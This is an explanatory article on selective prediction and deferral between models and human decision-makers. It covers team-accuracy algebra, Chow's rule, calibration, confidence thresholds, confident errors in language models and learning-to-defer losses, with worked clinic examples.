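# Accuracy of human and model decisions combined by selective prediction and deferral

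## Who decides each case, and how team accuracy is counted

In selective prediction, also called "confidence-based abstention" or "classification with a reject option", a machine learning model answers only the cases where its answer looks reliable and abstains on the rest. Abstention is often followed by deferral, in which a person decides the case. The case can also go to a more powerful model or wait for more data, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) points out. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace the idea to a 1970 study by Chow of classifiers that may decline to answer. Research in that line examines how accurate a classifier is on the cases it answers and how many it declines. Deferral complicates this because a person has to answer the declined cases and also makes mistakes.

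A clinic might photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to decide which patients should see an eye specialist. It has a trained grader and a model that gives each photograph a probability of disease. The clinic could let the model decide every case alone. In an advice design, the grader decides every case with the model's output on the screen. In a routing design, also known as selective automation, the model decides the photographs on which its confidence is high and the grader decides the others, so each photograph has exactly one decider. The share of photographs that the model decides is the coverage, the share that goes to the grader is the deferral rate, and the two add up to 1. A deferral rule determines which photographs go to the grader. The simplest rule compares the model's confidence with a threshold.

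These designs can be mixed, since a routing design can still include advice on the cases it defers. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), the designer chooses for each case whether to automate it and, if not, what to tell the human about the model's assessment. The paper's fact-checking experiment compared five policies. Two automated the statements on which the model was confident and sent the rest to people, either with or without the model's probability. The other three left every statement to people, who saw the full probability, a three-level signal, or nothing from the model.

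Some schemes have no separate category for routing. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three modes: automation; augmentation, in which the AI informs a human who decides; and collaboration, a sustained exchange in which each round builds on the last. It mentions splitting the work between human and machine only in passing, as a hybrid for tasks too large for people to handle alone.

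### Two meanings of "selective prediction"

Researchers use the term "selective prediction" for two different arrangements, and a result about one does not carry over to the other.

Bondi and colleagues use selective prediction to decide which photographs a human reviews. The photographs come from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, and roughly seven in ten such images contain no animal. A model filters out the blank images and sends a human only the ones it is uncertain about. The model's answer stands for the rest, so nobody catches the mistake if it discards a photograph with an antelope in the far distance.

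Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, use the same term for a design in which the human decides everything. They asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A model scored each cause separately. When a score was likely to mislead, the screen instead showed a message that the model "defers to you". The clinician still chose every treatment, whether or not the score was visible, so a model error could do harm only by swaying the clinician. "Selective advice" is a clearer name for this design, because hiding a score removes some advice but doesn't change who decides.

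### Who is in whose loop

The term "human in the loop" does not specify who decides. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), the typical definition requires only that human input stay in the process "at some level", which is too vague to be of practical use.

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, propose classifying systems by who makes the decision. In human-in-the-loop systems ("automate"), the AI decides, and people supply labels, corrections or advice. In AI-in-the-loop systems ("collaborate"), a human decides with the AI's support. One test they suggest is to imagine removing the AI. An AI-in-the-loop system would still exist, because people were already doing the job. They give an example of each type for each field they cover. In education, automated grading belongs under "automate" because the AI gives feedback based on common mistakes, while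 the instructor sets the grading policy and reviews uncertain cases. In medicine, treatment planning belongs under "collaborate" because the physician chooses and tailors a plan from candidates that the AI generates.

They see three differences between the two kinds of system.

- Control. A human-in-the-loop system is a largely autonomous agent that may ask people for specific help. An AI-in-the-loop system is an intervention in a decision process that people run.
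- Source of bias. Human-in-the-loop systems inherit bias mainly from historical data and from the domain knowledge that went into the model. AI-in-the-loop systems are open to a further bias, from the way people interpret the model's output.
- Evaluation. Developers judge human-in-the-loop systems by measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. For AI-in-the-loop systems Natarajan and colleagues want a wider evaluation that takes in the interaction itself, the goals of the whole decision process and considerations such as fairness.

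The contrast on bias is the least settled of these, because the same paper elsewhere lists the human expert's own biases among the main problems of human-in-the-loop systems.

"Human in the loop" is often used in the opposite sense. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the process needs in order to produce a decision. They call this person a "gate". Someone who can override a process that otherwise runs by itself is a "switch", and is *on* the loop. The handbook *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) also takes "human in the loop" to mean continuous, active participation in critical decisions. Natarajan and colleagues would classify most such systems as AI-in-the-loop, and *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) agrees that many systems labelled human-in-the-loop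 are really AI-in-the-loop.

In Natarajan's scheme, routing designs fall on the "automate" side. The grading example is a routing design, and *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) likewise describes human-in-the-loop as an AI that acts by itself and escalates exceptions and low-confidence cases. Advice designs, including selective advice, fall on the "collaborate" side. A model that decides alone has no human in the loop on either reading. Baum and Laux's definition fits routing less neatly, because the clinic's grader is a gate for the deferred photographs and has no part in the others. They allow for such mixtures by applying the label to each decision separately. For example, a car may need its driver's approval to change lanes but choose its own route.

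The "automate" label does not fully suit routing, however, because a clinic that measures only the model learns nothing about the photographs the model deferred.

### Counting what the team gets right

Team accuracy is the share of all cases decided correctly, whoever decided them. In a routing design it has two parts:

team accuracy = coverage × model accuracy on kept cases + deferral rate × human accuracy on deferred cases

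The accuracy of the model alone splits along the same line:

model accuracy = coverage × model accuracy on kept cases + deferral rate × model accuracy on deferred cases

The kept cases contribute the same amount to both, so they drop out when one subtracts the second line from the first:

gain over the model alone = deferral rate × (human accuracy − model accuracy, both on the deferred cases)

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, prove this identity for any test sample. They describe a deferring system as a model, a human and a policy that assigns each case to one of them. The bracket in the last line is what they call the average causal effect of deferral on the deferred cases, meaning how much more often the answer is right because a person gave it instead of the model.

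In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 photographs. The model alone would get 900 right, and the grader alone would get 850 right. The clinic defers to the grader on the 200 photographs for which the model's confidence is lowest.

| | Cases | Model right | Human right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept cases | 800 | 770 | 700 |
| Deferred cases | 200 | 130 | 150 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 900 | 850 |

The team gets 770 + 150 = 920 cases right. By the formula, its accuracy is 0.8 × 96.25% + 0.2 × 75% = 92%. The gain over the model alone is 0.2 × (75% − 65%), or 2 percentage points.

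The grader is less accurate than the model overall, with 85% of photographs right against the model's 90%, and gets only 75% of the deferred ones right. Deferring them still raises the team's accuracy because the model does even worse on them. If the clinic instead deferred 200 photographs at random, the model would get 720 of the remaining 800 right at its usual 90%, and the grader would get 170 of the 200 right. The total would be 890, which is 10 fewer than the model gets right alone. Random deferral can only produce a weighted average of the two accuracies, so any accuracy above that average comes from the choice of cases.

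The gain is also easily lost. Suppose the grader gets only 130 of the deferred photographs right, perhaps because people work differently when they see only hard cases. The team is then back at 900 correct decisions, and the clinic is paying for 200 human decisions that don't improve accuracy.

Results on real data show the same pattern. Palomba and colleagues tried seven deferring systems on four existing datasets and examined the most accurate system for each. On a hate-speech dataset, the human answers were more accurate than the model's by about 1.9 percentage points over all cases, and by about 29.5 points on the tenth of cases that the system deferred first. Deferring only that tenth therefore raised team accuracy by nearly 3 points (29.5 × 0.1), compared with 1.9 points from deferring every case. On a dataset of galaxy images, by contrast, the model was generally the better classifier.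 Deferral lowered accuracy there at coverages below 0.7, and its effect was not reliably different from zero even at 0.8 or 0.9.

A small deferral rate limits the gain however good the people are. In the Serengeti data, Bondi and colleagues reported an accuracy of 97.2% for the model and 96.1% for an individual human. A perfect router, which always picked whichever of the two was right, would have reached 99.4%. They chose a deferral rate of 1%, at which the team can beat the model by at most 1 percentage point.

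Team accuracy alone is not enough to tell how the cases were divided between the model and the expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) also reports coverage and the expert's accuracy on deferred cases, for an image task in which the experimenters set how many classes the expert knows. With 50 known classes, a confidence-based baseline reached a team accuracy of 81.9% at a coverage of 86.7%, and the expert got 64.4% of the deferred images right. The formula then gives the model an accuracy of about 84.6% on the images it kept. Calculating the gain from deferral would also require the model's own answers on the deferred images.

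Outside the laboratory, a case may have an answer from only the model or only a human. Palomba and colleagues contrast an online platform, which can run its moderation model over every post at no cost and compare the results with its moderators' decisions, with a hospital where the model diagnoses some patients and doctors diagnose the rest. The hospital has only one answer per patient, so it can at best compare patients just above and just below the deferral threshold, assuming they are otherwise alike. This comparison estimates the effect of deferral only at the threshold.

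### Better than either alone

By the same algebra, the team's gain over the human alone is coverage × (model accuracy − human accuracy), with both accuracies measured on the kept cases. In the example this is 0.8 × (96.25% − 87.5%), or 7 points. The team is therefore 2 points more accurate than the model alone and 7 points more accurate than the grader alone. Being more accurate than either alone is called complementarity. In a routing design, it requires the human to be more accurate on the deferred cases and the model to be more accurate on the kept ones. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), the system was about as accurate as its model with hardly any deferral, about as accurate as its best expert with nearly full deferral, and more accurate than both in between.

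In advice designs, the human decides every case, so team accuracy is the accuracy of the human's decisions after seeing the advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts cases by whether the human's own judgement, the model's output and the final decision were each right. If the question is yes-or-no and people never depart from an answer on which they and the model agree, the team beats the model when people correct more of its wrong outputs than they overrule right ones. For example, if the model answered 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, and the grader corrected 40 of its 100 errors but wrongly overruled 25 of its correct answers, the team would get 915 right. To beat the unaided human as well, people must use the advice to correct more wrong first judgements than they abandon right ones. Those abandoned right judgements indicate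 automation bias, in which a person follows a wrong output when their own judgement would have been correct.

Campagner and colleagues call deferral "delegation", because only one party gives the final answer, and contrast it with integrating two judgements. Integration can in principle get a case right that both parties would have got wrong alone, which deferral cannot do. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that, when there are more than two possible answers, a person discussing a case with a model may arrive at one that neither had proposed at the start.

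Complementarity, which many papers call synergy, seems to be uncommon. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found that, on average, combinations of people and AI do not outperform the better of the two. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the meta-analysis's 74 studies and found tentative evidence that synergy was higher where participants learned afterwards whether they had been right. The reanalysis is about people who receive advice, so neither result is much evidence about routing.

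Ferrario and colleagues also describe limits of complementarity as a standard. It compares a team only with its own members, so a team with 62% accuracy passes if its members score 60% and 55% alone, while a team with 95% accuracy fails if the model alone scores 96%. It can be established only once the true answers are known, so it can't guide the decision on a current case. It also doesn't measure how large the gain was or how much time and attention it took.

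Team accuracy counts a missed disease the same as a needless referral, and because it is an average, it can hide differences in who benefits from deferral. On a chest X-ray dataset, Palomba and colleagues found that deferral significantly improved accuracy for male patients over much of the range of coverage, but the improvement for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant.

### Figures from stored decisions

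Most published team accuracies come from retrospective simulation rather than from observing people and models working together. Researchers take human decisions and model outputs that were made separately on the same cases, apply a deferral rule, and count how many of the resulting answers are correct. This takes little effort, and one set of human decisions can be used to test any number of rules and thresholds. Bondi and colleagues produced their Serengeti figures this way. They measured human accuracy against a consensus of volunteers, so the reference answers were also stored human labels.

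Jabbour and colleagues state the underlying assumption that when the model abstains and tells the person so, the person decides exactly as they would if no AI were involved. In the clinic example, the 150 correct answers on the deferred photographs would come from a time when the grader graded all the photographs, including the easy ones, and had no reason to think about a model. The simulated total would still be 920 even if the grader got only 130 of the deferred photographs right in practice.

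## Deferring when the model is unsure

The simplest deferral rule is a threshold on the model's confidence. The clinic can use it without collecting data about the grader or retraining the model, and can adjust the threshold each day to the number of graders at work. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied the rule in cascades, where a small model passes cases to a larger one. They note that it often performs as well as schemes that change how the model is trained, although it uses no information about the second decider. The rule is also provably optimal under some conditions.

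### Chow's rule

*An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated machine reading of printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow weighted each possible outcome (an error, a rejection or a correct reading) and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Researchers now call the resulting rule Chow's rule and usually cite his 1970 study for it. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state the rule for any number of classes in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*.

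Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and a deferral costs c. Let p be the probability of the class that the model rates most likely. If the model answers with that class, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. Deferring costs c whatever the case. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

1 − p > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c

When p is exactly 1 − c, the two options have the same expected loss. Choosing the option with the lower expected loss in each case minimizes the total expected loss.

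With c = 0.1, ten deferrals count as much as one error, and the threshold is 0.9. If a photograph's top probability is 0.97, answering has an expected loss of 0.03, less than the 0.1 for deferring, so the model answers. At 0.7, the expected loss from answering is 0.3, three times the loss from deferring. If there are only two classes, the rule defers every photograph whose probability of disease lies between 0.1 and 0.9. With two classes and c above 0.5, the rule never defers, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

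When a human takes the deferred cases, c has to include both the human's time and the human's mistakes. If the grader's time on one photograph is worth 0.02 of an error, and the grader misreads 8% of photographs, then c is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.1. A grader who misreads a quarter of the deferred photographs, as in the earlier example, raises c to at least 0.25 even if their time is counted as zero, and the threshold falls to 0.75 or lower. Using one value of c for all cases assumes that the human is equally likely to be wrong on each of them.

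### Unequal costs and a band of scores

In screening, a missed disease usually costs more than a needless referral. Let q be the model's probability of disease, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The clinic has three options for each photograph:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Answer "no disease" | q × M |
| Answer "disease" | (1 − q) × F |
| Defer | c |

Deferring has a lower expected loss than answering "no disease" when q is above c/M, and a lower expected loss than answering "disease" when q is below 1 − c/F. The clinic should therefore defer the photographs with scores between those two values.

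If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 5 and a deferral costs 0.1, the model defers to the grader when the probability of disease is between 0.02 and 0.9. It defers a photograph with a 5% probability of disease because answering "no disease" has an expected cost of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, which is more than the 0.1 cost of deferring. If a miss cost 1, the same as a false alarm, that expected cost would be 0.05 and the model would answer. Without a grader, the clinic would minimize expected cost by classifying as diseased every photograph with a probability of disease above 1/6.

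*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives more general formulas that allow different penalties for deferring sick and healthy patients. A designer can also find a band without setting any penalties. Bondi and colleagues tried pairs of thresholds on a grid and kept the pair with the highest team accuracy under a cap on the deferral rate.

### Calibration and ranking

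Chow's rule compares a probability with a cost, so it needs a calibrated model. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to a group of answers, but only 85% of them are right. With c = 0.1, the model keeps those cases at a true expected cost of 0.15 each, although deferring them would have cost 0.1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class instead.

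Calibration alone does not make deferral useful, though. A model that is right on 90% of photographs and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the clinic cannot use that confidence to choose which photographs to defer. Confidence also has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. This ranking can be good even when the probabilities are off. If the clinic defers the fifth of its photographs with the lowest confidence, it will defer the same ones whether the model is calibrated or overstates every probability but keeps them in the right order.

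### The risk-coverage curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, use coverage and risk to describe what a model gains by abstaining. Risk is the average loss on the cases the model answers, which equals the error rate on those cases when every error counts the same. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The clinic's model has a risk of 10% at full coverage and 3.75% at 80% coverage (30 errors in 800 photographs).

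At one end of the curve, the model answers every case and its risk is its ordinary error rate. At the other end, it answers as many cases as it can without making any errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that, even when a perfect classifier exists, some distributions of cases force a learner of linear classifiers to reject every case if it must guarantee zero errors. A clinic that insists on no model errors may therefore have to defer every photograph.

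*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two usual ways to pick a point on the curve. One sets the highest acceptable error rate on the cases the model keeps, then maximizes coverage. The other sets the coverage, then minimizes the error rate, which suits a clinic whose graders can read only a limited number of photographs a day.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

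Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, prefer to fix the error rate because costs are often hard to quantify, such as the cost of an autopilot handing control back to a driver. Their method takes a trained classifier and finds a threshold.

1. Collect a sample of cases with known answers and sort them by the model's confidence.
2. Pick a threshold in the middle of the range and count the errors among the cases above it.
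3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the rate at which so few errors would turn up in the sample only with a very small, pre-set probability.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to keep more cases. If not, raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time, and report the final threshold with its bound.

The user chooses δ, the allowed probability that the whole procedure fails, and the method divides it among the steps of the search. Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001. At that level, a tight bound requires a lot of data. If the model keeps 500 of 1,000 sample cases and makes no errors on them, the bound on the true error rate for kept cases is still about 1.8%.

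They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with a model that was 93.5% accurate at full coverage. For a target error rate of 1%, the method kept 78.6% of the test images, and the model got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5% it kept 96.0%, with an error rate of 4.86%. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the method guaranteed an error rate of 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the model's top five.

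The guarantee applies only if the sample and the future cases come independently from the same distribution, so it lapses if the clinic buys a new camera or starts to see different patients. The sample's labels must also be correct. The guarantee limits the average error rate over all kept cases, but the rate for one group of patients can be much higher. The method also doesn't guarantee any particular coverage. If the model's confidence ranks cases badly, the method may keep very few of them, and Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the bound can then be far from the target.

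The guarantee doesn't cover deferred images, so calculating team accuracy also requires the human's accuracy on those images. In the CIFAR-10 example with the 1% target, the model defers 21.4% of images, which include nearly all of its errors. It would misclassify roughly 27% of the deferred images, so deferral raises accuracy only if a human classifies more than about 73% of them correctly.

### Errors made with high confidence

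The rule never defers errors that the model makes with high confidence. How much this matters depends on how many such errors there are, and recent measurements of their number in language models vary widely.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories to answer questions and state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 had a stated confidence of at least 80, and only 15 had one below 50. A rule that deferred every answer below 80 would have accepted those 120 errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers between 90 and 100. In one test condition, its answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5, but only 82.9% of them were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely over the scale, so a threshold can distinguish more among them.

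The AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On a medical benchmark, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5 and 0.644 for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. But the benchmark had only 108 scored questions, and GPT-5 was right on 94.4% of them, so its AUROC is based on about six wrong answers. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC is undefined.

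The ranking was weaker on much harder questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its stated probabilities were miscalibrated, but they still tended to be higher for its successes than for its failures (AUROC 0.714). This result covers only the upper half of the model's probability scale.

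Models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right about 69% of the time, but their calibration errors were 0.096 and 0.198. The worst model on the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a calibration error of 0.344.

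Sometimes a model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher on wrong answers. Deferring the low-confidence answers would then be a poor way to choose which cases the human should judge. The task is narrow, and the models tended to mistake a style of writing for the writer's age, but the result shows why a designer has to measure whether confidence is higher on right answers for the task at hand.

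The reply to the objection is that the risk-coverage curve already counts confident errors, since they are the errors that remain among the kept cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method caps their rate, and if there are too many, the designer can raise the threshold and defer more cases. This reply is good for a model whose confidence ranks its answers well, but much weaker for one like GPT-5.6 Sol in the audit. Nearly all of its answers had confidence scores between 90 and 100, so a threshold of 90 would defer almost nothing, and a higher one would depend on small differences within a narrow range.

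### A small model that defers to a larger one

Good confidence scores alone are not enough to make deferral useful. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to read reports of randomized medical trials. Each prompt names a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, and the model classifies the outcome as significantly increased, significantly decreased or not significantly different. Deferred cases went to Gemma 4 31B-it, a model about eight times as large but with no training on the task, and no person decided any of them.

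The small model was more accurate when it was more confident. Its expected calibration error on the 1,218 test prompts was 0.017. It was wrong on 7.3% of all prompts, 2.6% of the 80% it was most confident about, and none of the 35% it was most confident about.

The small model alone was right on 92.69% of the prompts, and the larger one alone on 87.52%. Li computed the combined accuracy at several deferral rates, using different methods to choose which prompts to defer. The last column below converts the figures for top probability into a number of prompts.

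| Share deferred | Prompts deferred | Lowest top probability first | Learned rule | Random choice | Right answers gained or lost, top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 121 | 93.35% | 93.35% | 92.18% | +8 |
| 20% | 243 | 91.71% | 91.63% | 91.66% | −12 |
| 30% | 365 | 89.66% | 89.66% | 91.14% | −37 |
| 50% | 609 | 87.68% | 87.77% | 90.11% | −61 |

Deferring the tenth of cases where the model was least confident added 8 correct answers. Li gives no interval for that difference and does not claim it as an improvement. Deferring the next tenth as well lost 20 correct answers, for a net loss of 12.

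The small model's errors were concentrated where its confidence was low. Of its 89 errors, 64 fell among the 243 prompts deferred at the 20% rate. But it still got 179 of these prompts right, while the larger model got only 167 right. Prompts that were hard for the small model were also hard for the larger one. After the first tenth, further deferrals mostly replaced the small model's answers with ones less likely to be right.

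When 30% or 50% of the prompts were deferred, deferring by confidence was even worse than deferring at random. On the more confident half of the prompts, the two models' totals differed by only 2 right answers, so it hardly matters which one answers them. Almost all of the larger model's disadvantage was in the less confident half, which the threshold sends to it.

Li also calculated the accuracy of a perfect rule, which would defer only the prompts that the small model gets wrong and the larger one gets right. There were 37 of these, and deferring them would give an accuracy of 95.73%. On another 100 prompts, the small model was right and the larger one wrong. The released model defers nothing, because an earlier version had lost accuracy at every deferral rate Li tried. A person reading the trial reports might do much better than Gemma, and would raise accuracy at a 20% deferral rate by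 getting more than about 74% of the deferred prompts right.

### When the second decider is no better

These results illustrate the other main objection, that a confidence threshold does not account for whether the second decider will do better. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) contrasts "heuristic confidence thresholds" with methods that learn when an expert is worth consulting.

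Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out when the missing information matters. The best possible rule defers a case when

probability that the second decider is right − probability that the model is right > cost of asking

If the second decider is equally accurate on every case, the first term is constant and the rule becomes a threshold on the model's confidence, as in Chow's rule with a fixed c. More generally, a confidence threshold is as good as the best rule if cases fall in the same order when ranked by the model's chance of being right as when ranked by its advantage over the second decider.

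They describe two situations in which the cases the model is least sure of are not the ones where deferring helps most. In the first, the second decider is a specialist. If the clinic's grader is excellent at diabetic eye disease but poor at everything else, a confidence threshold will also send the grader cases of other conditions, where the model is unsure but the grader is less accurate still. In the second, the labels are noisy, as with photographs so blurred that the recorded diagnosis is close to a guess. The model's confidence is low on these, but the grader does no better, so deferring them uses the grader's time without improving accuracy. A threshold can also fail when the data change, because the model's confidence may no longer match its accuracy.

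A designer can still take the human's average accuracy into account when setting the threshold, even though the method ranks cases by the model's confidence alone. Bondi and colleagues did this by choosing their band based on team accuracy on stored human labels. The same check on Li's data would have set the deferral rate at 10% or below. But a threshold can't account for variation in the human's accuracy that the model's confidence does not track. Rules that estimate the human's accuracy case by case try to exploit this variation.

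Whether such a rule beats a plain threshold depends on how much of that variation there is to learn. Li's learned rule, fitted on separate validation prompts, was no better than top probability at any deferral rate, and every interval for the difference lay within half a percentage point of zero. Li attributes this to how little the rule had to learn from, since the larger model could correct the small one on only 3% of the test prompts.

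## Deferring when the human is more likely to be right

Jitkrittum and colleagues described the best possible deferral rule for cascades. A clinic can apply it with a human as the second decider if it knows which photographs its grader reads well. This comparison rule defers a case when the human's probability of being right exceeds the model's by more than the cost of the human's time, expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error.

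Suppose 200 of the clinic's photographs are unusual. A cataract clouds 100 of them, and the other 100 show scars from earlier laser treatment.

| | Photographs | Model right | Grader right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | 100 | 70 | 65 |
| Laser scars | 100 | 85 | 95 |

Suppose a model and a human grader share 100 photographs with cataracts and 100 with laser scars, and the grader has time for 100 of them. The model would get 70 of the cataract photographs and 85 of the scarred ones right, while the grader would get 65 and 95 right. If the model's confidence matches its accuracy in each group, a confidence threshold sends the grader the cataract photographs. The team then gets 65 + 85 = 150 right, 5 fewer than the model alone. A rule that compares the grader's accuracy with the model's sends the scarred photographs instead, and the team gets 70 + 95 = 165 right. Even with time for all 200,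 the grader should leave the cataract photographs to the model. If each photograph the grader reads adds a penalty of 0.02 errors, the scarred ones are still worth deferring, because the grader's accuracy on them is 0.10 higher.

### Errors that the human and the model share

A routing design can't get a case right if the human and the model both get it wrong. The highest possible team accuracy is therefore 1 minus the share of cases that both get wrong, and the largest possible gain over the model alone is the share of cases that the model gets wrong and the human gets right.

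In the clinic's full set of 1,000 photographs, the model makes 100 errors and the grader makes 150. If their errors were unrelated, the grader would misread about 15 of the 100 photographs that the model gets wrong, and a perfect deferral rule would get about 985 photographs right. If both misread many of the same blurred images and share 60 errors, a perfect rule would get only 940 right.

In the two datasets from earlier sections that allow the calculation, shared errors were more common than they would have been if the two deciders' errors were unrelated. In the Serengeti photographs, the model was wrong on 2.8% of images and an individual human on 3.9%. If these errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 0.1% of images. The perfect router's accuracy of 99.4% implies that both were wrong on 0.6%, more than five times as many. In Li's experiment, where the second decider was a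 larger model, the small model made 89 errors. The larger model would have shared about 11 of them if its errors were unrelated, but it shared 52.

A real deferral rule can gain even less, because it has to predict who will be right before anyone knows the answer. It can do this only if the human's advantage varies with information available to the rule.

### Training a model to defer

The two probabilities in the comparison rule have to come from data. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer, which trains the model's answers and the deferral rule together:

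1. Collect training cases with the right answer and the human's decision for each.
2. Build a network that takes in a case and produces an answer and a probability of deferring.
3. Score the team on each training case. If the model decides, the loss is the model's loss. If it defers, the loss is the human's loss plus a fixed penalty for using the human.
4. Draw the choice between model and human at random, using the network's own probability of deferring, and adjust the network to lower the expected loss.
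5. In use, defer the cases whose probability of deferring is above one half.

With s = 1 for a deferred case, s = 0 for a kept one and γ for the penalty, the loss to minimize is

team loss = sum over cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (human's loss + γ)]

Madras and colleagues prove that if the human's loss is the same on every case, the method reduces to ordinary learning with a reject option, because the loss and the penalty combine into a single constant. They also tried a simpler version that sets two thresholds on the score of a trained model, as Bondi and colleagues later did.

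Madras and colleagues used real records but simulated the human decision-makers. On the COMPAS dataset, the model predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. On Heritage Health, it uses insurance records to predict whether a patient has other serious illnesses. A second neural network stood in for the judge or doctor and was trained with information the model lacked. On COMPAS, this information was whether the defendant went on to reoffend violently, so the network had the correct answer for every defendant who did. The simulated judge had an error rate of 24%, compared with 29% for the model.

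To imitate an inconsistent judge, they then reversed the second network's decisions with 30% probability for defendants of below-average age. This made the simulated judge less accurate overall than the model. At every deferral rate, the system that learned to defer was more accurate than one trained with a constant rejection cost. It deferred more of the older defendants, on whom the simulated judge was reliable, and fewer of the younger ones. The best combinations were also more accurate than either decider alone. This is good evidence that the method can find a pattern in the second decider's errors, but the experimenters had introduced this pattern themselves, and it was simple.

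### "Defer" as an extra class

Training a network to minimize team errors directly is difficult because a small change to the network usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, which gives no indication of how to improve it. Researchers instead minimize a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing it also minimizes team errors.

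Mozannar and Sontag, who wrote *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that the loss of Madras and colleagues is not consistent when extended to more than two classes. Their alternative treats "defer" as one more class. A network for K classes gets K + 1 outputs, which are positive and add up to 1. If q(class) and q(defer) are these outputs, the loss on a training case is

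loss = −log q(right class) − h × log q(defer)

where h is 1 if the human answered that case correctly and 0 if not. When the human was wrong, the second term disappears, and only raising the output for the right class lowers the loss. When the human was right, raising either output lowers it, and the two compete because the outputs have a fixed total.

Suppose that the human is right with probability H on cases of a certain kind. The loss is then lowest when

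q(class) = probability of that class / (1 + H)

q(defer) = H / (1 + H)

All the outputs have the same denominator, so "defer" is the largest exactly when H exceeds the probability of the most likely class. Choosing the largest output therefore applies the comparison rule with no penalty for using the human's time. For a scarred photograph with an 85% probability of disease and a grader who is right 95% of the time, the outputs are 0.85/1.95 = 0.44 for disease, 0.15/1.95 = 0.08 for no disease and 0.95/1.95 = 0.49 for "defer". The "defer" output is the largest, so the grader decides.

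An alternative is to train two separate models, one that answers the question and one that predicts whether the human will be right, and to defer when the second gives the higher probability. This method is also consistent. Mozannar and Sontag argue that it fails when the answering model is too simple to fit every case, because the model uses some of its limited capacity on cases that the human should take. They tested this on artificial data with two groups of cases, using models that can only draw straight boundaries and an expert that does well on one of the groups. Over 200 random trials, a variant of their loss gave a team accuracy 6.4 percentage points higher on average than separate training (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). The variant gives no weight to the right answer on cases the expert gets right, so the model can specialize in the others. The unmodified loss did no better than separate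 training.

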